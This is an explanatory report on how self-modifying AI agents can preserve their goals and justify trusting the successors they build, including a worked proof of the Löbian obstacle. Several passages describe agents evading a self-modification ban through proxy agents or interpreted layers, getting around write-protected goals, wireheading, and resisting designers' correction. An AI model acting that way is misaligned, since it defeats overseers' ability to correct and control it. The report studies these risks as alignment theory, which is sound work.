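# Goal preservation and trust preservation in agents that build their successors

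## The two questions an agent faces before it builds a successor

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. Chess programs and the controllers of warehouse robots are examples. Some agents can rewrite their own code, or write a new program and start it on another machine. Either step raises two questions. Does the new program have the same goal as the old one? And can the old program establish, before the new one runs, that running it will serve that goal?

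Goal preservation means that the new program has the old program's goal. Trust, in this field's narrow sense, means that the old program has justifiably concluded that running the new one serves the old one's goal. Either can occur without the other. An agent that reasons by strict logical proof may be unable to justify running an exact copy of itself, even though the copy has the same goal. It may also have excellent grounds for running a program whose goal differs from its own.

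Most of the theory builds on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a June 2013 draft paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff.

### Self-modification as building a successor

A program can overwrite part of its own code, or it can copy the new code to a second machine, start it there and shut itself down. In both cases the old code faces the same decision about handing control to the new code, and has the same information, so they are the same case in the theory. The agent that builds is the predecessor, and the agent that results is the successor. Self-modification is the special case in which the successor takes over the predecessor's hardware. One practical difference is that a predecessor that keeps running beside its successor can watch it and perhaps stop it, which is impossible for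 a program that has overwritten itself.

An agent banned from modifying itself would probably still face both questions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described two ways around such a ban. An agent with a strong reason to change itself could build proxy agents to run the computations it is forbidden to run, or it could add an interpreted layer on top of its fixed code and make its changes there. An agent that builds proxies has built successors without changing its own code.

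How much change counts as self-modification is hard to settle. When Yudkowsky (2013) announced the draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* on the forum LessWrong, commenters tried to define the boundary. A pocket calculator changes its own memory at every keystroke, but that hardly seems to qualify. One reader proposed checking whether a machine's table of rules changes, since a calculator stores new digits but never acquires a new rule for handling them. Another pointed out that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a programmable computer, also has a fixed table of rules and can still emulate a machine whose rules change. That reader did not see how to formalize the difference. Another suggestion was to keep an AI's algorithms fixed, including its goal, and let only its beliefs change. But a goal has meaning only in terms of certain beliefs, as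 the reader who suggested this noted, so keeping the code fixed does not by itself keep the goal fixed.

The exact border matters little for trust. An agent that looks up a fact before acting already relies on its later self to decide better once it knows the fact. One commenter thought that this kind of judgment about one's own future decisions is what separates the agents in the draft from contemporary AI.

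### The two registers

In a small example, two registers (computer storage cells that each hold a number) start at 0. The agent's goal is to set them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The only such numbers are 2 and 6, the solutions of x² − 8x + 12 = 0. The agent earns $20 if it succeeds and $0 if it leaves the registers alone, and it loses $1,000 for any other setting.

G stands for the goal, and ∅ stands for the null outcome, the harmless default that results when an agent takes no action. In the example, the null outcome is two registers that still hold 0. An agent's criterion of action is the condition an action must meet before the agent takes it. The agents in the 2013 paper have a strict criterion and take an action only if they have proved that it leads to G or ∅.

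The payoffs show why one might want such strictness. An agent that simply maximized expected dollars would write down a guessed pair only if it put the chance of being right above 1000/1020, or about 98 percent. The proof-based agent does not use probabilities. Without a proof, it leaves the registers at 0 and forgoes the $20. Its criterion is defective because doing nothing always satisfies "G or ∅", so the agent could sit idle forever. Yudkowsky conceded that satisficing, the policy of settling for any outcome that is good enough, is too weak a standard. This weakness does not affect the example, which is of interest only for what the agent can rule out.

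This report uses "proof" in the logician's sense. A theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Checking a proof therefore requires no understanding of its subject, and a fairly simple program can do it. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard example of a theory, covers the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Proving in PA that 2 + 6 = 8 and that 2 × 6 = 12 takes a few lines.

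The agent can't yet act on those few lines. It has to prove that a certain instruction leaves a 2 in one register and a 6 in the other, and for this its theory needs axioms about hardware as well as numbers. In an example axiom from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), a 64-bit instruction pointer (the counter that marks which instruction comes next) goes up by one at each cycle, unless it is about to overflow or a particular bit signals a jump. Such axioms describe a working chip very well, but they are much harder to find for a street or a stock market.

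A theory can prove false statements. Suppose that the agent's theory contains the false axiom "the instruction to write 3 in the first register stores a 2 there", and that nothing in the theory contradicts it. The agent can then prove, by valid steps, that writing 3 and 6 leads to G. When it acts, the registers hold 3 and 6, and it loses $1,000. The theory may well be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, but it is not sound, because a sound theory proves only true statements. The soundness schema for a theory T consists of the statements "if T proves φ, then φ is true", one for each formula φ.

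### Three claims about a successor

Building a successor is itself an action, so the predecessor's criterion applies to it. Before the predecessor hands over the registers, it has to prove that whatever the successor does with them will lead to G or ∅. If it succeeds, it licenses the successor, which means that it permits the construction because the construction meets its criterion. The proof has to cover three separate claims:

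1. The successor's criterion of action names G.
2. The successor acts only when it has a proof that its criterion is met.
3. What the successor proves is true.

Each can fail while the other two hold. A successor whose criterion requires a product of 12 but omits the sum may write 3 and 4 after correctly proving that they meet the criterion. A successor with the right criterion may contain a routine that writes its best guess whenever the search for a proof exceeds a time limit. A successor with the right criterion and no such routine may still reason from the false axiom about writing 3.

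Source code is evidence of very different value for these claims. Whether the criterion names G, and whether any path through the program reaches the registers without a proof in hand, are matters of design. A predecessor that can read the code can in principle settle them. Let b stand for any action open to the successor. A complete reading of the design then gives the predecessor this, for every b:

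> If the successor does b, then T proves "b leads to G or ∅".

What the predecessor needs in order to license is this, again for every b:

> If the successor does b, then b leads to G or ∅.

The only difference is that "T proves" is gone, and the soundness schema for T is what would permit removing it. When T is the theory in which the predecessor itself reasons, the predecessor accepts each theorem of T as soon as it has derived it, but this is different from proving in T that every theorem of T is true. A result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to that general proof. The predecessor may therefore be unable to license an exact copy of itself, even if the copy passes every inspection of its goal and design.

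### Why the predecessor cannot check actions one by one

If the trouble is vouching for the successor's proofs in general, the predecessor could seemingly avoid it by working out beforehand what the successor will do in each situation and checking each action on its own merits.

This works with the registers. The predecessor solves the quadratic, sees that the successor will write 2 and 6, and confirms that 2 and 6 are right. But it has then done the work the successor was meant to take over, so it no longer needs a successor. Where the successor is the better reasoner, the predecessor cannot do that work at all. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They knew instead that, for every move, the machine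 would search ahead and pick whichever option its evaluation rated best for winning the game.

The Vingean principle requires that a predecessor be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author. In the formalism, the predecessor may prove statements about the successor that begin "for every action b", as in the two displayed lines above, but it may not rely on a list of the successor's future actions. For instance, it may verify that the mechanism that writes to the registers responds only to a valid proof. If the goal were instead to find two large factors of a 600-digit number, the predecessor would not know which numbers the successor would write. It would not need to, provided it knew that the successor would write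 no pair without a correct proof.

A predecessor could also require the successor to show it each proof before acting on it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so this takes much less work than predicting the successor's actions, and it is a sensible precaution while the predecessor is still running. It doesn't help an agent that overwrites itself, because the original agent is no longer there to check the proofs. Even if the two agents run on separate machines, every action has to wait for the older, slower one, and if the successor builds its own successor, the chain of checks grows by another agent. The predecessor therefore needs a single conclusion that it can reach before it hands over control.

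### Goal and trust in combination

The register example has room for every combination of the two properties.

| Goal | Trust | In the register example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Present | The successor aims at sum 8 and product 12, and the predecessor has proved that its actions lead only to G or ∅. |
| Kept | Absent | The successor is an exact copy, but the predecessor cannot prove that the copy's theorems are true. |
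| Changed | Present | The successor aims at 2 in the first register and 6 in the second, and the predecessor has proved that its actions lead only to G or ∅. |
| Changed | Absent | The successor aims at product 12 alone, and the predecessor cannot rule out that it will write 3 and 4. |

The theory began with the case of the exact copy. The predecessor refuses to run the copy, even though running it would do no harm, at least if the theory the copy reasons in is sound. This refusal costs $20 if the predecessor could not have found the numbers itself. Refusing the successor that aims only at product 12 may save $1,000, but an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell the two cases apart.

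The successor that aims at 2 and 6 in that order has a different goal from its predecessor, because 6 and 2 would also satisfy G. The predecessor can still license it, since any outcome that meets the narrower goal also meets G. But if the first register could not store a 2, an agent with the original goal would write 6 and 2 and collect the money, whereas the narrower successor would do nothing. Doing nothing is ∅, so it does not violate the strict criterion. Trust under that criterion limits the harm a successor can do, but does not determine how much of the original goal the successor can still achieve.

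### How the question arose

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from September 2003, was an early, fully formal design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment in some ordinary and probably inefficient way. The other searches systematically for a candidate rewrite and a proof that, by the machine's present utility function (a numerical rating of how well things go), switching to the rewrite now is worth more than continuing the search. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches. A rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the searcher. Schmidhuber allowed it to replace even the utility function, provided that the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. His group's earlier practical systems had relied on observation, periodically undoing self-modifications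 that had not led to a measurable, lasting gain in reward.

Readers asked Schmidhuber what would keep later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful with all later rewrites taken into account, so one proof covers the entire sequence. If the rewritten machine still acts on proofs, the old machine has to show that acting on those future proofs will turn out well, which is again the claim about soundness. Schmidhuber's theorem that such rewrites are globally optimal assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. He acknowledged, citing Gödel, that the machine must pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove, but he treated this as a limit that human designers share. Yudkowsky later judged the criterion for switching to a rewrite to be underspecified.

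In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) considered the agent's motives and argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In the talk that followed, he added that an agent has reason to study its own workings closely and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. Both steps prepare the agent to check its successor. How to do that check was a separate problem. Yudkowsky presented it to a wider audience in a 2011 Singularity Summit talk on open problems in friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people.

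The 2013 draft grew out of Yudkowsky's work with Herreshoff and two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013. Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano contributed substantially at the first workshop. The word "tiling" in the draft's title describes a design whose agents approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, as identical tiles cover a floor.

Nearly all practical AI relies on testing, but Yudkowsky argued for starting from proof because the risk left by testing accumulates over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent 1 percent chance of failure, an agent has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred rewrites without one. Proofs carry no comparable risk at each step. If the axioms are true, the hundredth proof is as reliable as the first, while false axioms endanger the agent from the beginning. He limited the argument to changes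 that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the goal, and to early stages when self-modification happens within the predictable environment of a chip.

He wrote that the content of the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would ...", because it uses first-order logic, which is a poor fit for most of the world, and does not adequately handle probability or limited computing power. He defended the work by comparing it to chess. Someone who cannot describe how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not understand the game, he argued, even though being able to describe this is a long way from building Deep Blue.

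A reader objected that there are so many possible models of a future AI, perhaps ten billion of roughly equal likelihood, that work on any one of them will almost certainly prove irrelevant. The reader said one might as well use the Chinese economy as a model of a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping its basic prices fixed, and that a first formalism is useful because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do. This is a fair defense of the draft as a way to find problems, but it does not show that real systems will have those problems, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could be certain of the parallel with chess.

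The draft left agents that act on probabilities as the most open part of the program. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility and so never have to prove that an action will succeed.

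## Checking that a successor has the same goal

Before a predecessor licenses a successor, it has to establish that the successor's criterion of action names G. "The same goal" can mean that two agents contain the same code, rank outcomes the same way, or give the same guarantee about results. A successor can pass one of these comparisons and fail another, so the check may require more than comparing two lines of text, even though that seems to be enough for the two registers.

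### Same code, same ranking, same guarantee

Code is the easiest thing to compare, since a program can do it bit by bit. But this comparison is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Suppose a successor replaces the goal "the sum is 8 and the product is 12" with "one register holds 2 and the other holds 6". The text differs, but the same register settings satisfy both. A few lines of algebra prove the equivalence here, but no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same thing. A predecessor that insists on a proof will therefore reject some successors that have the same goal.

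Another successor keeps the original text but runs it on arithmetic that drops all but the last four binary digits of each result. The successor writes 10 and 14. Their sum, 24, becomes 8, and their product, 140, becomes 12. The numbers pass the successor's own check, but the successor loses $1,000.

Two agents that maximize expected utility have the same goal only if they rank gambles, as well as certain outcomes, in the same order. This happens when one utility function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, perhaps with a constant added. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected dollars gains $20 for a correct setting, gets nothing if it doesn't write one, and loses $1,000 for a wrong one. A successor that counts in cents has the same preferences. A successor that loses only $20 for a wrong setting ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but it will write any guess it considers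 more likely right than wrong, while its predecessor writes a guess only when it is at least about 98 percent confident.

An agent that acts on proofs requires only that every action of its successor lead to G or ∅. The successor that accepts only 2 in the first register and 6 in the second meets this requirement. So does an empty program, which writes nothing and has no goal. A successor with the same payoffs as its predecessor can fail the requirement. If it maximizes expected dollars, it will write a guess when it is 99 percent confident, and about one such guess in a hundred will cost $1,000.

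### Why an agent would keep its goal

The usual argument that agents will keep their goals is about how they rank outcomes. Omohundro described a case where a mutation or a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it used to value. An agent that foresees this and judges it by its current goal will avoid the change.

The same reasoning applies to changes that look attractive. Suppose the register agent could rewrite its payoffs to award itself a million dollars for leaving the registers at 0. After the rewrite, it would do nothing and value the result at a million dollars. But the agent judges the rewrite by its current payoffs, which give $0 for that result and $20 for writing 2 and 6, so it leaves its payoffs alone. Omohundro calls this tendency to preserve goals a drive, meaning that it will appear unless designers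 explicitly counteract it.

Omohundro named three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function is also a physical object. First, a utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the function stored in the agent has the value zero. Second, an agent whose function takes up a lot of memory might gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. Third, an agent in a conflict may benefit from adding a preference for retaliation to its utility function and showing the result to its opponents, which makes its threats credible. Omohundro credited this last case to Carl Shulman. It is the least contrived, since it needs only an opponent who can read the agent's goal and reacts to it.

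Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model an agent acts in discrete steps. At each step it chooses an action in the world, and along with it the utility function or the policy that it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The agent rates each option by a recursive formula:

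> Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′)]

Here h is the history so far, a is the option, and h′ is the history after the environment has responded. E is the average over possible responses, weighted by their probability. V(h′) is the value of everything that follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

The formula leaves two choices to the designer. The first is whether the agent judges the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have after the change. The second is whether the agent, when it calculates V, assumes that its current policy or the newly installed one will choose later actions.

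| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions from | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Encourages it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | None | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The newly installed policy | Discourages it | Resists correction |

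To illustrate the hedonistic agent, Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. A hedonistic agent sends the command because it then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no other policy can do better. It can play any moves afterwards, as long as nobody restores the old function.

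The ignorant agent may corrupt its goal by accident. It gives the same rating to any two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in how they rewrite the agent, so it has no reason to avoid a harmful rewrite. Self-modification here is broad enough to include a Mars rover damaging its own computer by driving into a rock.

A realistic agent does not issue the chess command, because its future self would play worse chess. The general proof works forward through time, starting from a policy that acts optimally by the original utility function. If a replacement would act worse after some possible observation, it cannot make up for this after other observations, because the current policy is already optimal in those cases. The agent assigns every possible observation some probability, so the replacement has a lower expected value and the agent does not install it. Any policy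 it does install also acts optimally, so the argument repeats at the next step.

Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a similar agent will not modify its utility function, but his agent modified itself only if doing so brought a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes.

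The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own actions lead to. It does not show that the agent keeps its code or its full ranking of outcomes. For example, a register agent that knows the answer could accept a successor that rates writing 3 and 4 as a worse mistake than writing 5 and 5, although the original payoffs treat them alike, because the successor will write neither pair. The theorem also assumes that observations and utilities do not depend on how the agent has modified itself, and the model has no memory limits. These assumptions rule out all of Omohundro's exceptions. For instance, if an opponent backed down after reading the agent's new utility function, the agent's observations would depend on the modification.

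Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since those agents maximize the quantity that measures performance. The two failures are more informative because they show that an agent has to foresee the effects of a modification and judge them by its current utility function, and that a designer who never thought about self-modification could easily leave out either requirement.

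All this gives the agent a motive to keep its goal, but not a way to do so. In the model, keeping the present utility function is one of the available options, and the agent knows how every option will affect it. An agent that writes a successor from scratch has to work out what goal a long program pursues. The realistic formula also averages over the successor's actual choices, which a predecessor can't calculate if the successor reasons better than it does. Everitt and colleagues named the assumption that the agent knows the consequences of its options as the next one to relax.

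### Barnacles

A proof-based agent with the criterion "G or ∅" doesn't even have a reason to keep its goal unchanged. It can license a successor that requires both G and another condition B, for the same reason that it can license the one that insists on 2 and 6 in that order. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft discusses such additions as "barnacles", which attach to a goal and are passed on with it.

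B can be almost anything. If B is "today is Tuesday", the successor will collect the $20 only on Tuesdays. If B is "the building is empty", a successor that can set off the fire alarm has a reason to do so, and this would not violate a criterion that concerns only registers.

An agent that requires G and B can license a successor that requires G, B and C, but not one that requires G alone, because G does not guarantee B. Over several generations, successors can therefore add conditions but can't remove them. For example, let B be "the first register holds 2" and C be "the second register holds 2". No setting satisfies G, B and C together, so the third agent never writes anything. Each license was valid by the criterion of the agent that gave it, and the original guarantee still holds because the registers still contain 0.

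The criterion does not favor successors with barnacles, since a successor without B passes just as easily. Barnacles would have to come from something else, perhaps a programming error or a narrower goal that happened to make a proof shorter. Still, a predecessor that relies on this check alone will not detect them.

An agent that maximizes expected utility would notice that a successor that works only on Tuesdays forgoes $20 on every other day, so it would prefer to build one without the condition. But a careless addition to a utility function can do more damage than one to a criterion, because an extra term can make it worthwhile to violate G, whereas an extra condition can at worst make the successor do nothing about the registers. Suppose the successor's utility function consists of the original payoffs plus $2,000 for a 3 in the first register. The successor's best action is now to write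 the 3, which gains $1,000 after the penalty by its own payoffs but loses $1,000 by its predecessor's.

Even a term that never leads to a violation will compete with the original goal for time and resources. For example, a term for the number of backup files rewards the successor for each additional file, whereas a condition requires nothing more once the successor has met it.

A maximizing predecessor will therefore reject any term that it expects would lower its own utility. It can still accept a term that leaves its utility unchanged. For example, a term that adds a cent for a 2 in the first register makes the successor write 2 and 6 instead of 6 and 2, and the predecessor values both results equally.

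A designer of proof-based agents could add a separate criterion for self-modification that requires the modified agent to have an equivalent goal. This criterion can also help with the obstacle from Löb's theorem. It has to distinguish an agent's changes to itself from the other things the agent builds, and the simplest way to do that is in hardware.

### Hard-wiring the goal

A designer could put the goal in memory that the agent cannot write to and let the agent rewrite everything else. The text of the goal would then stay the same through any number of rewrites. But the text has no effect until other code reads it, and the agent can rewrite that code. The successor with four-digit arithmetic had the original text, and write protection would not have stopped it from writing 10 and 14. A rewritten program that looked for "the first register" at a different address would fail in a similar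 way.

The designer could also protect the arithmetic, the table of addresses, and the code that searches for proofs, but each addition leaves the agent with less to improve. For a goal about people or streets, the designer would also have to protect whatever the agent uses to recognize them, which may be the part that most needs improvement.

Write protection also covers only one machine. An agent could get around it by building one of Omohundro's proxy agents on another machine, because the proxy need not contain the protected memory. An agent that still acts on its original goal has a reason to give its proxies that goal, but then the agent's own check of its successors preserves the goal, rather than the write protection. A check that lets barnacles into a rewrite will also let them into a proxy.

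Protected memory is still useful against accidents and intruders. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro called the utility function the "most precious part" of a system. He expected systems to store their data redundantly in several locations, with error detection, and to defend against intrusion. Engineers already have very good methods for keeping stored data intact.

### How long a stored goal can last

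*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed specification of a goal for millions or even billions of years. The paper examines whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a fixed goal for that long, which requires accurate storage among other conditions. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

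The basic method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of flipping. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 percent. The chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient codes can make the chance of error in long messages arbitrarily small while multiplying the storage by only a small constant.

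Computation needs protection too, since errors could build up over a long series of operations. A system can split the work into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common output. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that a computation of w operations would take roughly w log(w) operations with this protection, which is feasible even when w is huge.

The calculation assumes that the data are discrete and that errors are independent. Nearly all AI systems use discrete data because they run on digital hardware. A meteor that hits the computer violates independence because it destroys all the copies inside at once. Keeping copies on other continents protects against this, but not against an error in the design. If every copy of the successor uses the four-digit arithmetic, every copy will vote for 10 and 14.

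Storage therefore need not be the weak point. Finnveden and colleagues thought the remaining risk came from learning. Any system that acts competently in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are not cleanly separate from what it learns, they can change even when it processes correct data correctly. Humans seem to lack this separation, storing their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Finnveden and colleagues thought it plausible that such changes would be exceptionally rare in future systems, but saw no way to be confident of it. Researchers have since measured goal drift in language models, both during a run and from one generation to the next.

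### When the agent's model of the world changes

Learning can also remove the objects that a goal refers to from an agent's model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that it treats as possible. An ontological crisis occurs when a goal defined in the old ontology has no clear meaning in the new one.

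This can happen even with the registers. The agent's axioms might treat each register as a single cell, until the agent learns that the machine keeps every value both in main memory and in a faster cache, and that the two copies can briefly differ. G does not specify whether both copies must hold a 2.

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility function refers only to its own inputs, since these stay the same when its model of the world changes. Everitt and colleagues define utility on histories of actions and observations, so their theorem does not need to cover such crises. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about its effects on the world. Its inputs are only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the proxy. Omohundro's chess robot has the same defect if its utility function is the number in its internal counter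 of games won, because it can raise that number without playing or changing its goal.

De Blanc proposed using a function φ to translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into several old states with probabilities attached. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state is the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities. A second function translates in the other direction. The agent chooses both functions so that translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back matches the original model's prediction as closely as possible. The functions should also preserve what the models predict about the agent's sensors. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs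 from another, and had a program search for the functions that minimized the total.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search got stuck in several inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as intuition suggests.

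If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the same φ would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the translation, not from anyone's choice, and a different measure of mismatch might produce a different number. If it did, a successor with the same utility function but a different translation rule would have a different goal, so a predecessor has to check the rule as well.

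De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and for agents whose sensors and motors stay the same, and it requires too much computation for large models. His paper leaves open how to translate a goal about atoms into quantum physics.

### What a design needs in order to keep its goal

For a goal such as G, the predecessor must prove that the successor accepts exactly the same outcomes as it does. Proving that the successor accepts only those outcomes excludes a successor that aims at product 12 alone, and proving that it accepts all of them excludes barnacles. An agent that maximizes expected utility must instead compare how it and its successor rank gambles. Either comparison requires a design in which the predecessor can locate the successor's goal, the code that interprets it, and the rule that will carry it over into a new model of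 the world. The design must also apply the check to agents on other machines, not only to the agent's own code.

If the goal is mixed up with everything the system has learned, a predecessor can't directly compare its goal with its successor's. Finnveden and colleagues suggested keeping the original system as a reference. In a difficult case, an institution could start a fresh copy that has had no opportunity to drift, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgment. It could present the arguments to several copies in different orders, since a verdict that depends on the order is suspect. It could also give a less-informed copy a faithful summary of what a more-informed copy wants to do, and ask whether that would break a rule the less-informed copy never wanted broken.

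The three authors noted that a summary with gaps can make a good decision sound terrible, so the less-informed copy would need a very high threshold for raising the alarm. An institution that was still worried could steer its systems away from arguments that caused trouble, or stop philosophical and even technological progress altogether. Such measures would keep the goal stable, but few goals would justify them.

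An agent that preserves its goal will also preserve any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. They saw a similar problem in value learning, where an agent starts with a provisional utility function and revises it as it learns what people want. If the agent judges the future by its provisional function, it sees each later revision as a loss and has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The designer has to make the learning procedure part of the goal, so that the agent counts a successor with the same procedure and a revised estimate as having the same goal.

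## Licensing one successor and where the proof stops

A predecessor that has confirmed its successor's goal must still prove that running the successor leads to G or ∅. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft sets out this proof in a few lines of logic. Most are easy to prove, but the predecessor cannot prove one of them if both agents reason in the same theory.

### The proof the predecessor needs

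In the draft's notation, the predecessor is A₁ and the successor is A₀, so the numbers count down toward the agent that finally acts on the world. Both agents reason in a theory T, which contains Peano arithmetic and axioms about the registers. "T ⊢ φ" is a statement made outside T, meaning that T proves φ. "□φ" means "there is a proof of φ in T" and is written in T's own language, so it can be a step in a proof in T. T's language can express this because Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers, which makes checking a proof a calculation.

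Let S(a) abbreviate "action a leads to G or ∅", where this describes what the instruction a would do to the registers if an agent issued it. The draft instead writes S(a) as a logical implication from the action to the outcome, but that implication is true whenever the agent doesn't take the action, so every action the agent never takes would count as safe.

The predecessor's criterion of action is then:

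> (1) A₁ does a only if T ⊢ S(a)

For the instruction to write 2 and 6, some arithmetic and the hardware axioms are enough. To build the successor, the predecessor needs the same kind of proof:

> (2) T ⊢ S(build A₀)

The predecessor tries to derive this from the successor's design. Let b stand for any instruction that would change the registers, and suppose that the successor issues one such instruction or none. By reading the code, the predecessor can prove that the successor changes the registers only if it has a proof in T that the change leads to G or ∅:

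> (3) T ⊢ for every b, if A₀ does b, then □S(b)

This line is the full result of the inspection. It contains S(b) because the successor's criterion refers to G, and it holds for every b because every path through the program to the registers requires a proof. If the successor's criterion required only a product of 12, the line would contain "b leads to a product of 12" instead of S(b).

The successor might also search forever without finding a proof. The predecessor therefore has to show that an idle successor does no harm:

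> (4) T ⊢ if A₀ does nothing, then ∅

This follows from the hardware axioms, since a register that holds 0 keeps it until an instruction changes it. Allowing ∅ makes the predecessor's proof much easier. If only G counted, the predecessor would have to prove that the successor will succeed, which requires knowing that a solution exists and that the successor will find it.

For a successor that does act, the predecessor needs to prove that its action leads to G or ∅:

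> (5) T ⊢ for every b, if A₀ does b, then S(b)

The successor either acts or does nothing, so (4) and (5) together give (2). To get from (3) to (5), the predecessor has to remove the box in front of S(b). It could do so if it could prove that T is right about every such instruction:

> (6) T ⊢ for every b, if □S(b), then S(b)

The rest of the proof would be short. Suppose the successor does b. Then T contains a proof that b leads to G or ∅, and since T is right about such instructions, b does lead to G or ∅.

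Statement (6) is the part of the soundness schema that deals with register instructions. The full schema makes the same claim about every formula:

> (7) T ⊢ □φ → φ, for each formula φ

Statement (6) covers even the proofs that nobody has found yet. If T were inconsistent, these would include proofs that harmful instructions are safe.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

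> (8) If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) states that a consistent system T can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can prove A. So if T cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that any proof of that statement would be correct.

The proof of the theorem relies on three facts about the box:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Once a proof exists, T can verify it by calculation.
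- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of an implication and a proof of its first half combine into a proof of its second half.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can prove that whatever it proves, it can also prove that it proves.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to its own provability. For any φ, Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The argument assumes that T ⊢ □φ → φ and takes eleven steps.

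| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T can verify its proof of step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Combining proofs |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Combining proofs again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | T can prove that it verifies its proofs |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Step 8 is equivalent to L |
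| 10 | □L | T can verify its proof of step 9 |
| 11 | φ | Steps 8 and 10 |

The first six steps hold for every φ, true or false, and show only that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. Step 7 assumes that if φ is provable, then φ is true. With this assumption, T proves L and then φ. The argument does not depend on what φ is about.

For the registers, let φ be the statement that writing 3 and 4 leads to G or ∅. If the predecessor could prove (6), it could prove in particular that if T proves this statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem it could then prove the statement itself:

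> (9) T ⊢ S(write 3 and 4)

But 3 and 4 add up to 7, so T also proves the opposite:

> (10) T ⊢ not S(write 3 and 4)

A theory that proves both is inconsistent, so if T is consistent, the predecessor cannot prove (6). Its derivation stops with the box still in place.

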